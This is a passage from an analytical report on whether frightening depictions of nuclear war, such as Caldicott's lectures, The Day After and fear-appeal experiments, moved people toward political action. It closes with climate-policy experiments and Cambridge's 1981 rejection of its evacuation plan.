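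The same article describes a study from the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Abanoub Riad, a public health researcher in the Czech Republic, found no reliable recent questionnaire on nuclear anxiety, so his team adapted Cold War questions and gave them to almost 600 university students. About 40 percent felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war. Students who followed the news more often were more anxious in general, but Riad cautioned that he had surveyed them only once and could not determine cause and effect.

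## What films and lectures about nuclear war did to their audiences

Before-and-after studies come closer than the surveys of activists and survivalists to showing whether the physicians' picture of nuclear war changed anyone. Nobody seems to have done one with the audiences of Helen Caldicott's lectures. But in November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, whose writer had drawn on PSR's material, and researchers tried dozens of times to measure the reaction. Viewers became even less hopeful of surviving a nuclear war, and some looked for a way to act, but their opinions on nuclear policy did not change.

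### Caldicott's "bombing run"

Caldicott gave versions of the same speech for years. Synapse reported an audience of 180 at the University of California, San Francisco, in April 1981. The Harvard Crimson's *Panel Stresses Danger of Arms Race* describes about 1,000 people packing a hall for a panel that included her. Sheldon (2014), who founded the women's disarmament group that Caldicott helped organize in 1980, still remembered Caldicott's map of what one bomb could do to a city.

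In *Stop the Nuclear Madness*, a lecture given in Marquette, Michigan, at the invitation of student nurses, Caldicott (1986) described a nuclear explosion "to shock you into reality" so that people could hear the rest. She asked who had never heard the description, which she said was called "the bombing run," and decided to skip it, but then gave it anyway. She had her listeners close their eyes and imagine that they had ten minutes left. Then she described a large bomb exploding where they sat and the burns and injuries it would cause, mile by mile outward. She said that anyone who reached a fallout shelter would suffocate in it.

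The bombing run took up only a small part of Caldicott's talk that evening. She spent much more time on her meeting with Reagan, the weapons industry, television preachers and the danger of a computer error. If someone in Marquette joined a peace group the next day, they may have been persuaded by her description of burns, by her political arguments, or both.

Her requests to audiences varied widely. At Harvard she urged the public to educate itself and work for peace. In Marquette she said committees and meetings didn't "do a damn thing." She wanted five million people to give up their jobs, occupy Congress that September, and stay until the government agreed to halve the arsenals by 1990 and eliminate them by 2000.

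That last request was hard for a newcomer. A listener who agreed would lose his job, and the effort would fail unless millions of others came too. She also dismissed committees, disparaging the easier things a nurse in Marquette might have done. She offered Gandhi and Martin Luther King as proof that ordinary people could win, which may have strengthened some listeners' belief in collective action without telling them what to do that week.

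Other PSR speakers avoided politics. One said in a recorded interview held by the University of Florida that they tried to stick to the message that nuclear war was not survivable and that officials should plan accordingly. Listeners who accepted this learned what the government should do but were given nothing to do themselves.

The same speaker described *The Last Epidemic* (1980), a 48-minute film from Impact Productions that featured PSR's lecturers along with some physicists. Its doctors, scientists and military experts argue that the world could not survive even a limited nuclear war. The physicians' own casualty papers did not go that far, since 93 million Americans survived the full-scale attack in Abrams's scenario. Another film combines a Caldicott lecture to students with footage of Hiroshima survivors, according to the catalogue of ACMI, an Australian film museum. Freeze groups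 showed *The Last Epidemic* at meetings across the country, so its audiences were probably already sympathetic. Researchers don't seem to have tested its effect on viewers.

### *The Day After*

ABC's *The Day After* reached people who would never have gone to a freeze meeting. About 100 million watched it on November 20, 1983, more than had seen any previous television film. In *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, a history of the broadcast, Overpeck (2012) lists the sources that the scriptwriter, Edward Hume, gave for his research, including a book by Caldicott, *The Last Epidemic* and material from PSR. The film is therefore a fair, if imperfect, test of how the physicians' message affected a general audience.

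The ABC television film *The Day After* follows a doctor, a farm family and others around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas. After the attack, the staff of the only working hospital treat everyone they can while falling ill themselves. Farmers scoff at an official instruction to scrape off the contaminated topsoil and replant. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told reporters that ABC was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar," a reference to the administration's assurances about survival. But no character takes a political position, and viewers see nobody trying to prevent the war.

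Both sides expected the film to provoke a strong reaction. Conservative commentators predicted hysteria, and the White House communications director, David Gergen, said it would leave many people feeling hopeless. Freeze groups hoped for recruits. They sent out kits for viewing parties and prepared local members for interviews, and PSR members appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programs around the broadcast. PSR doctors cleared their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers. According to *War of the Worlds Revisited*, a study of the film's effect on mood, psychiatric and pediatric associations issued warnings, and FEMA took on extra staff in case the film distressed viewers.

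The hotlines stayed mostly quiet. ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, most of them favorable, or one for every 100,000 viewers.

### What changed and what did not

The best-designed study with a published summary is Schofield and Pavelchak's *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), a household survey of the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. Fiske reviewed this team's early results along with those of other researchers, who used national, local and classroom samples and surveyed people anywhere from minutes to months after the film. The table combines the two accounts.

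| What researchers measured | After the broadcast |
|---|---|
| Time spent thinking about nuclear war | Rose, then faded after several weeks |
| Expected shelter, medical care, food and order after an attack | More pessimistic |
| Expected chance of surviving, and wish to survive | Both fell |
| Worry and hopelessness | Rose in several studies but not in all |
| Views on arms control and defense spending | No measurable change |
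| Belief that one's own political action could help | No real change according to Fiske, a fall according to Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Intention to act against nuclear war | Rose, especially among viewers |

The pessimism about shelter and medical care matters most for the redirection hypothesis because these are the beliefs the physicians wanted to change. One evening of television changed them, even though most people already rated their chances of survival as poor. A vivid account of nuclear war can therefore lower what hope people have left, at least for a while, as the first step of the hypothesis requires.

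The films and lectures did not generally change audiences' policy preferences. Fiske cites fourteen works for this, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Two are news stories, nine were unpublished papers at the time, and two report on the same team's work. Still, researchers using different questions and samples kept getting the same result. Overpeck adds that pollsters at George Washington University found support for the freeze unchanged, and *Time* reported a poll in which support for Reagan's nuclear policies had risen.

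*The Day After* could not have added many supporters to the nuclear freeze, because about eight in ten Americans already supported it. People also take their political views largely from family, friends and long-held values, and a single program rarely shifts them. Fiske argues that the film made people think about nuclear war more often, and that people who think more about an issue usually become more firmly committed to the side they already leaned toward. Overpeck describes two families whom a television news program followed. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda for disarmament, while the Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it would stir people into action. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed" and strengthened his resolve to keep a deterrent. He then ordered faster work on missile defense.

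Some viewers called a toll-free antinuclear number, PSR and other groups, but mainly for information. Accounts of calls to the government differ. Overpeck reports that White House operators needed a day to count theirs, while Fiske found no flood of calls or letters. Thousands of calls would overwhelm a switchboard but still be a tiny response from 100 million viewers.

It is harder to settle whether the film lowered political efficacy, people's sense that their own actions could help prevent a war. Fiske, who had read Schofield and Pavelchak's early papers, wrote in 1986 that the film had essentially no effect on it, but their 1989 article reported a decline. The change may have been too small for her to count, or it may have emerged only in the fuller analysis. The later article deserves more weight on this point because it reports on the same households before and after the film, though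 one survey in one period cannot outweigh all the others.

Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents lost hope of surviving, felt more passive and thought they had less influence, yet they were more likely to say they would do something about nuclear weapons. If the decline in their sense of influence was real, these results fit neither redirection, which requires political efficacy to rise, nor fatalism, which requires people to withdraw.

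The householder whose letter to Congress was worth 0.2 to him shows how this could happen. Suppose the film makes him care more, raising the value he puts on prevention from 200 to 300, but also makes him doubt himself, lowering his estimate of the chance that his letter will help from 1 in 1,000 to 0.8 in 1,000. The letter is now worth 0.24 to him, so he is slightly more likely to write it even though he has less faith in it. The film may have made people care more without making them feel more capable. That motivation would fade along with the worry, whereas a gain in confidence might have lasted longer.

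Intentions are much easier to change than behavior. Fiske found that researchers could trace hardly any protest to the film, and nobody seems to have checked whether the people who said they would act did so.

### Why people who did not watch changed too

Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who had not seen the film. Newspapers, magazines and talk shows had discussed it for weeks, and people who read or talked about it also thought more about nuclear war. Fiske cites one group of researchers who concluded that this coverage had caused the temporary rise in concern. An experiment by another group suggested that warnings about the film made it more upsetting, because people expected it to disturb them.

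Other explanations are possible. The first interview alone may have made people notice a subject they usually ignored. The news was also frightening in the autumn of 1983. The Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and arms talks were stalled over new American missiles bound for West Germany. Nobody can separate these effects without a comparison group that missed both the film and the news, and such a group would have been almost impossible to find.

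In 1970 Donald Granberg and a colleague named Faye studied people who saw *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary about the bombings, and published the results in 1972. The audience became more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but did not change its views on nuclear policy. Fiske was struck by how closely these findings matched studies of *The Day After* more than a decade later. The documentary presumably had far less publicity than ABC gave *The Day After*, so the pictures themselves probably caused some of the change in feelings.

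McClenney and colleagues compared people who had and had not seen a film depicting nuclear war, and found that the film had no significant effect on psychological responses. Their results suggested that any influence the film had came from changing people's sense of control over political events.

### The argument over numbing

Caldicott and her critics both accepted Robert Jay Lifton's idea of psychic numbing. According to *Helen Caldicott, “Stop the Nuclear Madness”*, a Voices of Democracy teaching guide to the Marquette lecture, she designed the bombing run to break through the numbness. Sandman and Valenti argued in 1986 that it usually made the numbness worse.

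Sandman and Valenti reasoned that Americans could not be apathetic, because polls showed that they knew how serious the danger was. Most adults did not seem terrified either, because they reported little fear. The two concluded that people must be working to suppress their fear, and compared such a person to someone who denies that his house is on fire. Frightening details might persuade a calm homeowner to buy a smoke alarm, but they would only drive the man in the burning house deeper into denial. Psychologists had mostly found that scarier messages work better, but Sandman and Valenti pointed out that those experiments dealt with matters such as smoking and seat belts, where people begin with little fear.

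They recommended reassurance instead, by which they meant anger at those responsible, love for the people at risk, hope, and a first action that was easy, public and likely to succeed. They thought signing a petition could make a person more committed, because he would then look for reasons to justify it. Caldicott's plan to occupy Congress was almost the opposite of such a first step.

One weakness in their diagnosis of numbness is that people can know about a danger and rarely think about it, even if they aren't suppressing anything. Fiske warned against assuming that everyone secretly shares the activists' alarm. An interviewer would hear much the same answers from someone who was numb as from someone who was busy with other things.

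Studies of *The Day After* help to distinguish numbness from apathy. After the film, viewers thought about nuclear war more, and one cable television poll found them far less likely to put it out of their minds. If most had been holding back terror, scenes of burned and dying people should have made them avoid the subject more. Less-educated viewers, who had probably paid less attention to the issue before, reacted most. Sandman and Valenti expected frightening speeches to "startle the apathetic into fresh attention." The film seems to have had this effect on a great many people, so there may have been more apathy and less numbness than they supposed.

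The concern about viewers' mood after the film was justified. Some viewers described the film as depressing and numbing, and the household survey found a more passive and hopeless public. Steyaert (1985) had predicted that viewers would become less willing to act, because the film frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers' intentions to act increased instead, at least at first. The effect faded quickly, but this does not help decide the question, since people also lose interest in ordinary news within weeks.

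Sandman and Valenti could also reply that *The Day After* was milder than Caldicott's lecture. They noted that it was less frightening than people had expected, and television viewers could leave the room, as some did. No one measured how numb people reacted to a "bombing run" lecture like hers, and Sandman and Valenti acknowledged this by calling their conclusion a wager.

PSR's Jane Wales became convinced that the time for "bombing runs" was past when someone interrupted a speech to ask what people could do. The questioner was hardly numb, since he or she knew the facts and wanted a task. The incident is better evidence that the speech offered no usable response than that it paralyzed people.

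### The people whom lectures recruited

Sandman and Valenti acknowledged that thousands of activists traced their start in the movement to a speech by Caldicott. By April 1981, about three years after she revived PSR, the group had some 4,000 physician members, according to Synapse. Her lectures probably deserve part of the credit, since she was its president and best-known speaker.

However, the activists' stories leave out the people who heard the same lectures and didn't join. Suppose 1,000 people hear the bombing run, 20 join a group and the other 980 do nothing. The 20 can truthfully say that the lecture changed their lives, even though an accurate survey of the whole audience would show almost no effect. Some of the 20 might also have joined anyway. Sheldon attended another Caldicott event in 2014 with a crowd of about a hundred, which she describes as fairly elderly, enthusiastic and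 full of familiar faces. Speeches clearly kept some committed people going for decades.

The closest thing to a controlled trial of a lecture is *Effects of a didactic and guided-imagery intervention regarding horrendous death*, a University of Maryland thesis on 152 college students. Some of them watched a videotaped lecture that asked them to picture a loved one dying horribly in a nuclear war. They were no more likely than the others to sign a petition supporting PSR's position. Signing takes seconds, so the result weakens the case that vivid images alone produce action. But the students had not chosen to come, and watching a professor on videotape is very different from hearing Caldicott in person.

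The polls on *The Day After* could not have detected a small number of converts. If the film had turned one viewer in a thousand into an activist, the movement would have gained 100,000 people, but a poll of 1,500 viewers would have included only one or two of them. The polls therefore don't rule out the view, which Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after “The Day After”* (2018) still expresses, that the film had a major role in shaping public opinion. But 100,000 new activists should have shown up in marches or in the freeze groups' own records. Overpeck found that some people joined vigils and groups around the time of the broadcast, but found no mass turn to the freeze afterward. PSR's position paper at the time claimed that more people wanted to become active, but it cited no research. The freeze campaign had grown fastest the year before the film.

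## Experiments on fear, efficacy and political action

People chose to attend Caldicott's lectures, and those polled after *The Day After* had also lived through weeks of alarming news. Experiments can avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to hear different messages. American researchers ran several such experiments on nuclear war from the 1950s to the 1980s. A frightening message from a trusted speaker could increase support for a public program, at least on a questionnaire, but fear was much less reliable at getting people to act. Nobody seems to have tested the redirection hypothesis directly. The closest evidence comes from climate research, where offering people an easy remedy has sometimes reduced their support for a costlier public one.

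### Frightening parents about fallout

When researchers began testing messages about fallout shelters, the best-known experiment on fear was a 1953 study by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, in which high school students each heard one of three lectures on dental hygiene. Matrai (1982), in *The Effects of Two Levels of Fear Appeal on Attitude*, recounts that a week later the students who had heard the mildest lecture were following its advice the most, and those who had heard the most frightening one the least. Janis and Feshbach concluded that people who are badly frightened and get too little reassurance may avoid the subject. If so, speakers on nuclear war, a much more frightening subject, should keep their tone mild.

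Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller thought a strong fear appeal could still work if the audience trusted the speaker and the danger threatened the listener's family. *The Use Of Fear Appeals*, a summary of their 1965 paper, describes how they tested this on 90 members of a parent-teacher association in Flint, Michigan. Everyone heard a taped interview in which the speaker argued for community fallout shelters instead of family ones. The frightening version included 13 statements about injury or death to the listener's spouse and children. The researchers introduced the speaker to some groups as a professor of nuclear research, and to others as a high school sophomore whose information came from a term paper.

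The frightening tape changed attitudes more than the mild one when the speaker was a professor, but the two tapes did equally well when the speaker was a sophomore. However, the frightening tape produced significantly more anxiety only when the professor was speaking. The sophomore's listeners may not have been frightened, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an untrusted speaker does frighten people.

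All of Hewgill and Miller's frightening statements were about families, so they did not compare threats to the family with threats to the listener. F. A. Powell (not the Powell who wrote about doomsday models) made that comparison in an experiment published the same year, using messages in favor of a nationwide shelter program. According to *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984), he used a strong and a mild message, aimed each at the listener, the family or the nation, and added a control group that heard no message.

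Powell expected the strong message to work better when it threatened the family, because ignoring a danger to one's children conflicts with being a good parent. He expected the mild message to work better when it threatened the listener, who could avoid the subject. According to Matrai, only the first prediction came true. When the threat was to the listener, the strong message worked no worse than the mild one, but it also did not frighten people more. Matrai suspected that any message about fallout was so alarming in the 1960s that both of Powell's messages were frightening. Later writers often cite Powell for the rule that threats to loved ones persuade better than threats to oneself. His results suggest this, but his strong and mild threats to the listener did not produce different levels of fear.

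### What a month did to students' opinions

In his Michigan State University master's thesis, *The Immediate and Delayed Effects of Fear Appeals on Attitudes*, Wahrman (1963) asked whether the effect of a frightening message would grow with time or repetition. He recorded two six-minute radio interviews in which a graduate student with acting experience played an expert from a fictitious "Nuclear Research Center." The expert recommended community shelters in both interviews, but mentioned the dangers of radiation, including bone cancer and genetic damage, 20 times in the frightening one and only a handful of times in the mild one.

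Wahrman started with 212 students, but absences and his need for equal groups left him with 96 who heard a tape and 15 who did not. They rated eight statements about shelters, for a total score between 0 and 32. The table shows how much the average scores had changed about a month after the last tape.

| What the students heard | Average score at the start | Change about a month later |
|---|---|---|
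| Mild tape, once | 19.6 | −1.2 |
| Mild tape, twice | 21.5 | +2.0 |
| Frightening tape, once | 21.7 | +2.1 |
| Frightening tape, twice | 19.8 | +1.3 |
| No tape | 19.5 | +0.7 |

Students who heard the frightening tape once ended up significantly more favorable than those who heard the mild tape once, as Wahrman had predicted. But the mild tape worked just as well when students heard it twice, and no group ended up significantly more favorable than the students who heard nothing. The groups' scores also differed by up to 2.2 points before the tapes played, more than any group's score changed afterward. The safest interpretation is that six minutes of tape had very little effect.

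Wahrman first tried out the tapes on 65 other students. The frightening tape made half of its listeners anxious, compared with one in 25 for the mild tape. In the experiment itself, however, the two tapes caused about the same discomfort. Students who did not change their minds tended to say that the predictions were not firmly based on fact. A listener who found Caldicott's lecture unbearable could have reacted the same way, since nobody had fought a large nuclear war and any prediction about one was open to doubt.

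Doubt about a message's source also seemed to reduce support for it. Greenberg and Miller's *The Effects of Low Credible Sources on Message Acceptance*, which the federal Office of Civil Defense approved for publication, describes an experiment with 45 adults from a parent-teacher group in rural Michigan. All read the same argument for building schools underground, where they could double as shelters. Twenty-four were also told that it came from a sales brochure written by men recently indicted for unethical business practices. On a scale from 8 to 40, their support averaged 23.9, against 27.1 for readers told nothing about the source. Greenberg and Miller call the difference significant, but their figures imply that one this large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100, slightly above the usual limit of 5. A third of those told of the indictments still rated the salesmen quite trustworthy.

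If these results hold, physicians were well placed to use fear effectively, because the public trusted them more than it trusted most campaigners. Brody's worry that doctors who cooperated with civil defense would lend it their credibility also looks reasonable. But even trusted speakers often fail to frighten people. Boster and Mongeau combined 40 published experiments with 7,016 participants and found an average correlation of .36 between how frightening a message was meant to be and how frightened people said they were, which explains only about 13 percent of the variation in reported fear. They thought crude questionnaires weakened the measured link, and that better ones might raise the correlation to about .50, which would explain 25 percent.

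The shelter experiments also come closer to testing the redirection hypothesis than the researchers intended. Hewgill and Miller's speaker asked parents to give up on a private remedy, the family shelter, and support a public one. Frightened parents who trusted him did shift toward that view. But the public remedy was still a shelter, and parents expressed their support only by marking a scale. Everyone also heard the same argument about family shelters, so the researchers varied fear but not belief in private protection. The experiments therefore cannot show whether losing faith in family shelters contributed to the result.

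### Fear as a way of recruiting activists

At least one experimenter used fear to promote prevention before PSR existed. Haefner's 1956 message urged a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, with inspection by an international agency. Wahrman reports that a mild version persuaded more people than a frightening one when Haefner measured their opinions immediately afterward. Two weeks later, only the people who had heard the frightening version still differed significantly from a control group. But the mild group narrowly missed significance, so the apparent advantage of fear over time is very small. The result is also based on whether people agreed with a single statement.

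By the 1980s researchers wanted to know how people reacted to imagining their own deaths, as Caldicott asked her listeners to do. *Attitudes and reactions to nuclear weapons*, a University of Southern California dissertation, divided 216 students into four groups. Some imagined and wrote about what would happen to them in a major nuclear war, and others did the same for an earthquake. Among students committed to some strategy for preventing nuclear war, those who had imagined the war thought they were more likely to die in one than those who had imagined the earthquake did. Among uncommitted students it was the other way around. *Attitudes and reactions to nuclear weapons* interprets this as a way of reducing fear.

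If that is right, a lecture that dwelt on burns would further alarm people who already had a strategy and make everyone else feel safer. This is close to what critics of the "bombing run" feared. It also fits an idea researchers had proposed in the late 1960s, that listeners may judge a danger less likely as a speaker makes it sound worse. But the students had chosen their own commitments, so committed and uncommitted students probably differed in many other ways. They also reported only their judgments of the risk, and a student who thinks a war unlikely might still sign a petition.

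McClenney and Neiss's 1989 paper and *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, describe three studies, the first of which was about *The Day After*. In the second, the researchers gave each person a message about the nuclear arms issue that was meant to frighten them, to strengthen their sense of efficacy, or only to inform them. The researchers then recorded what people remembered, what they said they would do and whether they took political action.

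Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men who received either of the others, while women who received it were more likely to act. McClenney and Neiss attributed this to how men learn to deal with fear, which they called the "macho" response. People who showed less denial and people who had said they intended to act were also more likely to do so.

A split like this could go unnoticed in an ordinary poll. Suppose 20 out of every 100 people would write to Congress after hearing only the facts. If fear raised that to 26 among women and lowered it to 14 among men, the average for an evenly mixed audience would still be 20, and a pollster would conclude that fear had no effect. Caldicott had helped organize a women's disarmament group, and the student nurses who invited her to Marquette were probably mostly women, so she may often have been speaking to the people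 on whom her method worked best. But one experiment is weak evidence for that. The difference between men and women may well not appear in a second experiment, and the explanation about male upbringing would need its own test.

McClenney and Neiss did not find that building up efficacy worked better than plain information. In their third study, they used data from the second to examine how attitudes led to behavior. A sense of power over political events and a lack of denial seemed to shape people's intentions, which then shaped their actions. Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986), whose study Fiske reviewed, had also linked people's intentions to their faith in political action. In both cases people already held the important beliefs, so neither result shows that a speaker could create them in an evening.

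Fox and Schofield (1989) gave 111 students the chance to sign a real petition. Students tended to sign if nuclear war was more on their minds and if they had started with a stronger sense of political efficacy. Signing a petition is better evidence of political action than promising to act, but students brought their prior efficacy with them, and those who already believed in petitions would presumably sign more of them. A sample of this size could also miss real differences. If the students had been split into only two groups and half of one group had signed, about three-quarters of the other would have had to sign for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

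Salience is the more promising of the two for the physicians, because lectures and films clearly could make people think about nuclear war, if only for a few weeks. This suggests that the bombing run played a modest role by reminding people who already believed in political action of an issue to act on. That would explain why activists credited a speech for their start in the movement while polls showed no effect. It might also explain why the videotaped lecture at Maryland brought PSR's petition no extra signatures, if few of the students had any political confidence to begin with.

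### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

A direct test of the redirection hypothesis would give some people reason to think that private protection works and others reason to think it does not, and then compare how much each group did to demand prevention. No experiment of the period seems to have done this. McClenney and Neiss varied fear, information and efficacy. Powell varied fear, as did Hewgill and Miller. Researchers asked about belief in shelters or promoted it, but none tried to dispel it in a randomly chosen half of their participants.

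The researchers could have run the experiment using only accurate messages. They could have told one group that three feet of earth cuts radiation to about a thousandth and that most of the country's land would escape the blast. They could have told another that a covered hole does little for a family near an explosion and that few doctors would be left to treat them. Half of each group could then have learned about a political campaign that had worked, and everyone could have been offered the same petition.

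If the discouraging message redirects people toward political action, more of those who read it should sign. If it usually makes people fatalistic, fewer should sign, at least among those who heard nothing about successful campaigns. Varying the information about campaigns separately matters because PSR's speakers usually combined a claim about shelters with a call for political action. An experiment that gave people both at once could not show which had affected them.

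Convincing people that shelters were useless would probably have had only a small effect on political action. Suppose the householder from the start of this report values preventing a war at 200 while he still trusts his shelter, which he thinks gives him an even chance of saving something he values at 100. A doctor who convinces him that the shelter is useless adds 50 to what he would lose in a war, so prevention is now worth 250. He thinks his letter to Congress has one chance in a thousand of helping, so its value to him rises from 0.2 to 0.25. If the doctor had instead persuaded him that the letter was twice as likely to help, it would have been worth 0.4.

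On this reasoning, redirection has a real effect, but it adds to the stakes, whereas political efficacy multiplies them. Redirection should work best on people who have a lot of faith in shelters and at least some in politics. The survivalists whom Tyler and McGraw studied had faith in shelters but none in politics, so even higher stakes would be multiplied by zero and produce no political action. Most Americans already had little faith in shelters, so doctors could do little to reduce it.

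If 20 percent of people would sign a petition after an encouraging message about shelters and 25 percent after a discouraging one, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a difference that small. The nuclear experiments described here had between 45 and 216 participants, so even if one of them had made this comparison, it would probably have missed the difference.

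### Two dollars for the rainforest

Climate change poses a similar problem for anyone who wants to frighten people into action, since nobody can prevent it alone. In *Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation*, Palosaari, Herne and colleagues (2022) describe an adequately sized experiment with 1,517 Americans, representative of the country by gender, age and ethnicity. A journal reviewed their plan before they collected any data, which guards against publishing only the experiments that work, a habit they thought had distorted earlier research on fear.

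The researchers showed some participants four threatening pictures and asked them to write about the climate risk they found most threatening. The others saw neutral pictures and wrote about the climate topic they knew best. Half of each group then read that anyone could help, because about 12 cents given to the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, an alliance of 53 countries, would prevent a ton of greenhouse gas emissions. The average American emits 17 tons a year, so a person could cancel out a year's emissions for about $2. Everyone then divided $2 between themselves and the coalition, in whole dollars, and the researchers paid out accordingly.

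The pictures and text changed how frightened and how capable people felt, but threat had no significant overall effect on what they gave. It worked no better with the efficacy message than without it, and it made no more difference to Republicans than to anyone else. The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting even a small effect of threat. In their terms, a small effect would mean that if half of the people who saw neutral pictures gave at least a dollar, about 58 percent of those who saw threatening ones would. They concluded that frightening people raises donations by no more than a very small amount, compared with getting them to think about the subject.

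The result fits two theories poorly. According to the extended parallel process model, which grew out of protection motivation theory, a threat moves people to act only if they believe they can do something about it; otherwise they deal with their fear instead of the danger. The threatening pictures should then have worked mainly on people who had read about the 12 cents. According to the stage model, frightened people will seize on any remedy that is even somewhat plausible, so the pictures should have worked on everyone. Neither pattern appeared, but the evidence against the first theory is weaker because it depends on a difference between two differences, which has about twice the margin of error of a simple comparison.

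Earlier climate experiments had been inconclusive. Palosaari and colleagues describe one from 2001 in which five photographs of floods, insect plagues and the like made a text about the greenhouse effect more frightening to 120 people. It was unclear whether the photographs led anyone to order an energy-saving light bulb. In a 2016 dissertation, Scharks gave 1,083 people ten cents each to keep or donate and found that his messages had no significant effect. Sixty-four of them donated to an organization that opposed the scientific consensus. But Shrum (2021) found that people who wrote about the risks of climate change gave more to fight it than a control group did.

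These results may be less contradictory than they look. The comparison group in the $2 experiment had also just looked at pictures and written about climate change, so both groups were already thinking about the subject. If salience moves people to act, as Fox and Schofield's petition suggests, then a frightening lecture and a dull one could be about equally effective, and both would be more effective than no lecture.

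Unlike the audience at a PSR lecture, participants in the donation experiment were alone at their computers, with no neighbors beside them and no meeting to attend the following week. The efficacy message told them that a small payment would offset their own emissions, not that citizens can change what a government does. Giving two dollars is also a smaller sacrifice than giving up an evening. But in both settings, people who become more frightened, and even more confident, do not necessarily act. Researchers who studied *The Day After* found the same gap between feeling and action when they checked whether viewers' intentions had led to protest.

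Health research has produced more encouraging results. The largest meta-analysis that Palosaari's team cites, by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), puts the average effect of a threatening message at 0.29 standard deviations, which means about 61 percent of people who received such a message would score above the typical person who did not. But earlier meta-analyses had mixed attitudes and intentions with behavior, and frightened people may say they will change mainly because saying so makes them feel better. Most of the research also concerns topics like smoking and vaccination, where a frightened person can go to a clinic.

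### Private remedies and support for public policy

Other climate researchers have studied something closer to the second step of the redirection hypothesis, that people who believe less in private protection demand more prevention. They mostly tested it in reverse, by reminding people of a modest remedy and seeing whether those people then wanted less from the government.

*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (Werfel, 2017) reports survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. Werfel asked a random share of them to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. These people were then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among those who had done more. Listing their own efforts seems to have made them feel that households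 were already dealing with the problem.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, ran six experiments on another easy remedy, a plan to enroll households in green electricity unless they opted out. People who learned of the plan became less willing to support a carbon tax. The researchers thought the plan gave them false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When people were told how little the plan would achieve, support for the tax recovered and they liked the plan no less.

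That last result is the best experimental support for the redirection hypothesis. The physicians, too, told the public that a small measure would accomplish very little, and some people who had been counting on it might then have accepted that they needed a larger one. The result also suggests that the doctors could have made their point without ridiculing shelters, since people can support small and large measures at the same time, as most Americans did with evacuation plans and the freeze.

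Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), however, found in *Moderating spillover* that getting people to focus on their own environmental behavior rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Someone who recycles may come to think of herself as an environmentalist and vote like one. A family that digs a shelter might likewise become more politically engaged, because the shelter would often remind them of nuclear war. The effect of a private measure on political action probably depends on whether people see it as a solution or as a first step.

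Saving electricity also differs from digging a shelter. A household that turns down the heating reduces emissions a little, so it has some reason to feel that it has done part of the job. A family that builds a shelter has done nothing to make war less likely, so it would lack the sense of progress that seems to explain the Japanese result. That leaves the weaker motive in the householder's calculation, that a family with a shelter has less to lose.

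The policies also differ. A carbon tax costs voters money and is unpopular enough for support to rise or fall noticeably. The freeze required nothing of the public and most people already favored it, so doctors who destroyed people's faith in shelters could win few new supporters. They would have had to get existing supporters to write letters and go to meetings, which is more demanding than anything measured in the tax experiments or by the $2 donation.

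## What towns, hospitals and legislatures did

Most of the experiments measured only questionnaire answers. The decisions of city councils, hospitals and Congress show whether demand for prevention led to action and whether that action changed policy, the last two steps of the redirection hypothesis. Opponents of civil defense won most clearly where refusing had few consequences. They had less effect on Congress, which kept raising civil defense spending slightly, and the United States never adopted the freeze.

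### Cambridge rejects its evacuation plan

In the spring of 1981 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent almost three hours on a state plan for evacuating the city. In a nuclear crisis, residents were to drive west on Route 2 to Greenfield, more than 100 miles away, and live in schools and other public buildings. Helen Caldicott testified for PSR. George Kistiakowsky, a retired Harvard chemist who had helped build the first atomic bombs, also testified, and said people escaping along Route 2 would only die more slowly. The Harvard Crimson's *Councilors Debate Nuclear 'Threat'* quotes him but not Caldicott, so her part in the decision is hard to judge.

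The councilors talked mostly about traffic and blast. Saundra Graham called the relocation plan a farce and said rush-hour traffic already jammed the roads leading to Route 2. Daniel Forbes, a state civil defense official, replied that the peace movement had failed year after year and that the Soviets had a similar plan. If the country had a good relocation plan, he said, it would probably never have to use it.

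The following week the council ordered the city's civil defense director to stop planning an evacuation. According to McKibben's *Cambridge To Advocate Disarmament*, the director was to campaign instead for disarmament and for SALT II, an arms limitation treaty the Senate had not ratified. An order by Councilor David Wylie stopped distribution of the evacuation plan and called for a publication explaining why only disarmament by all nations could protect the city.

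That summer the city mailed a ten-page booklet, *Cambridge and Nuclear Weapons*, to 30,000 homes for less than $6,000. The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (3)* (1981) reported that the council suggested readers inform themselves and then tell their leaders what they had concluded. Sandman and Valenti would later recommend easy first steps like these to speakers. Requests for copies came from as far away as Seattle, and officials in Baltimore, Sacramento and Madison were interested in using the booklet as a model.

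The council's reasoning closely resembled the redirection hypothesis. Members argued that people who learned the full effects of a nuclear war, and their own chances of surviving one, would be more likely to favor disarmament, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Reprints Civil Defense Brochure*. Nobody seems to have surveyed the city before and after the mailing to test this claim.

The closest thing to a test came in November 1983, when Cambridge voters defeated an ordinance that would have made work on nuclear weapons illegal in the city. The vote was 60 percent to 40, according to Physics Today's *Cambridge nixes ban on nuclear-weapons activity*. The result does not refute the council, because a voter could consistently want both superpowers to freeze their arsenals and oppose a ban on local research. But it does show that a majority would not go as far as a ban in a city where nearly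 every household had received the booklet.

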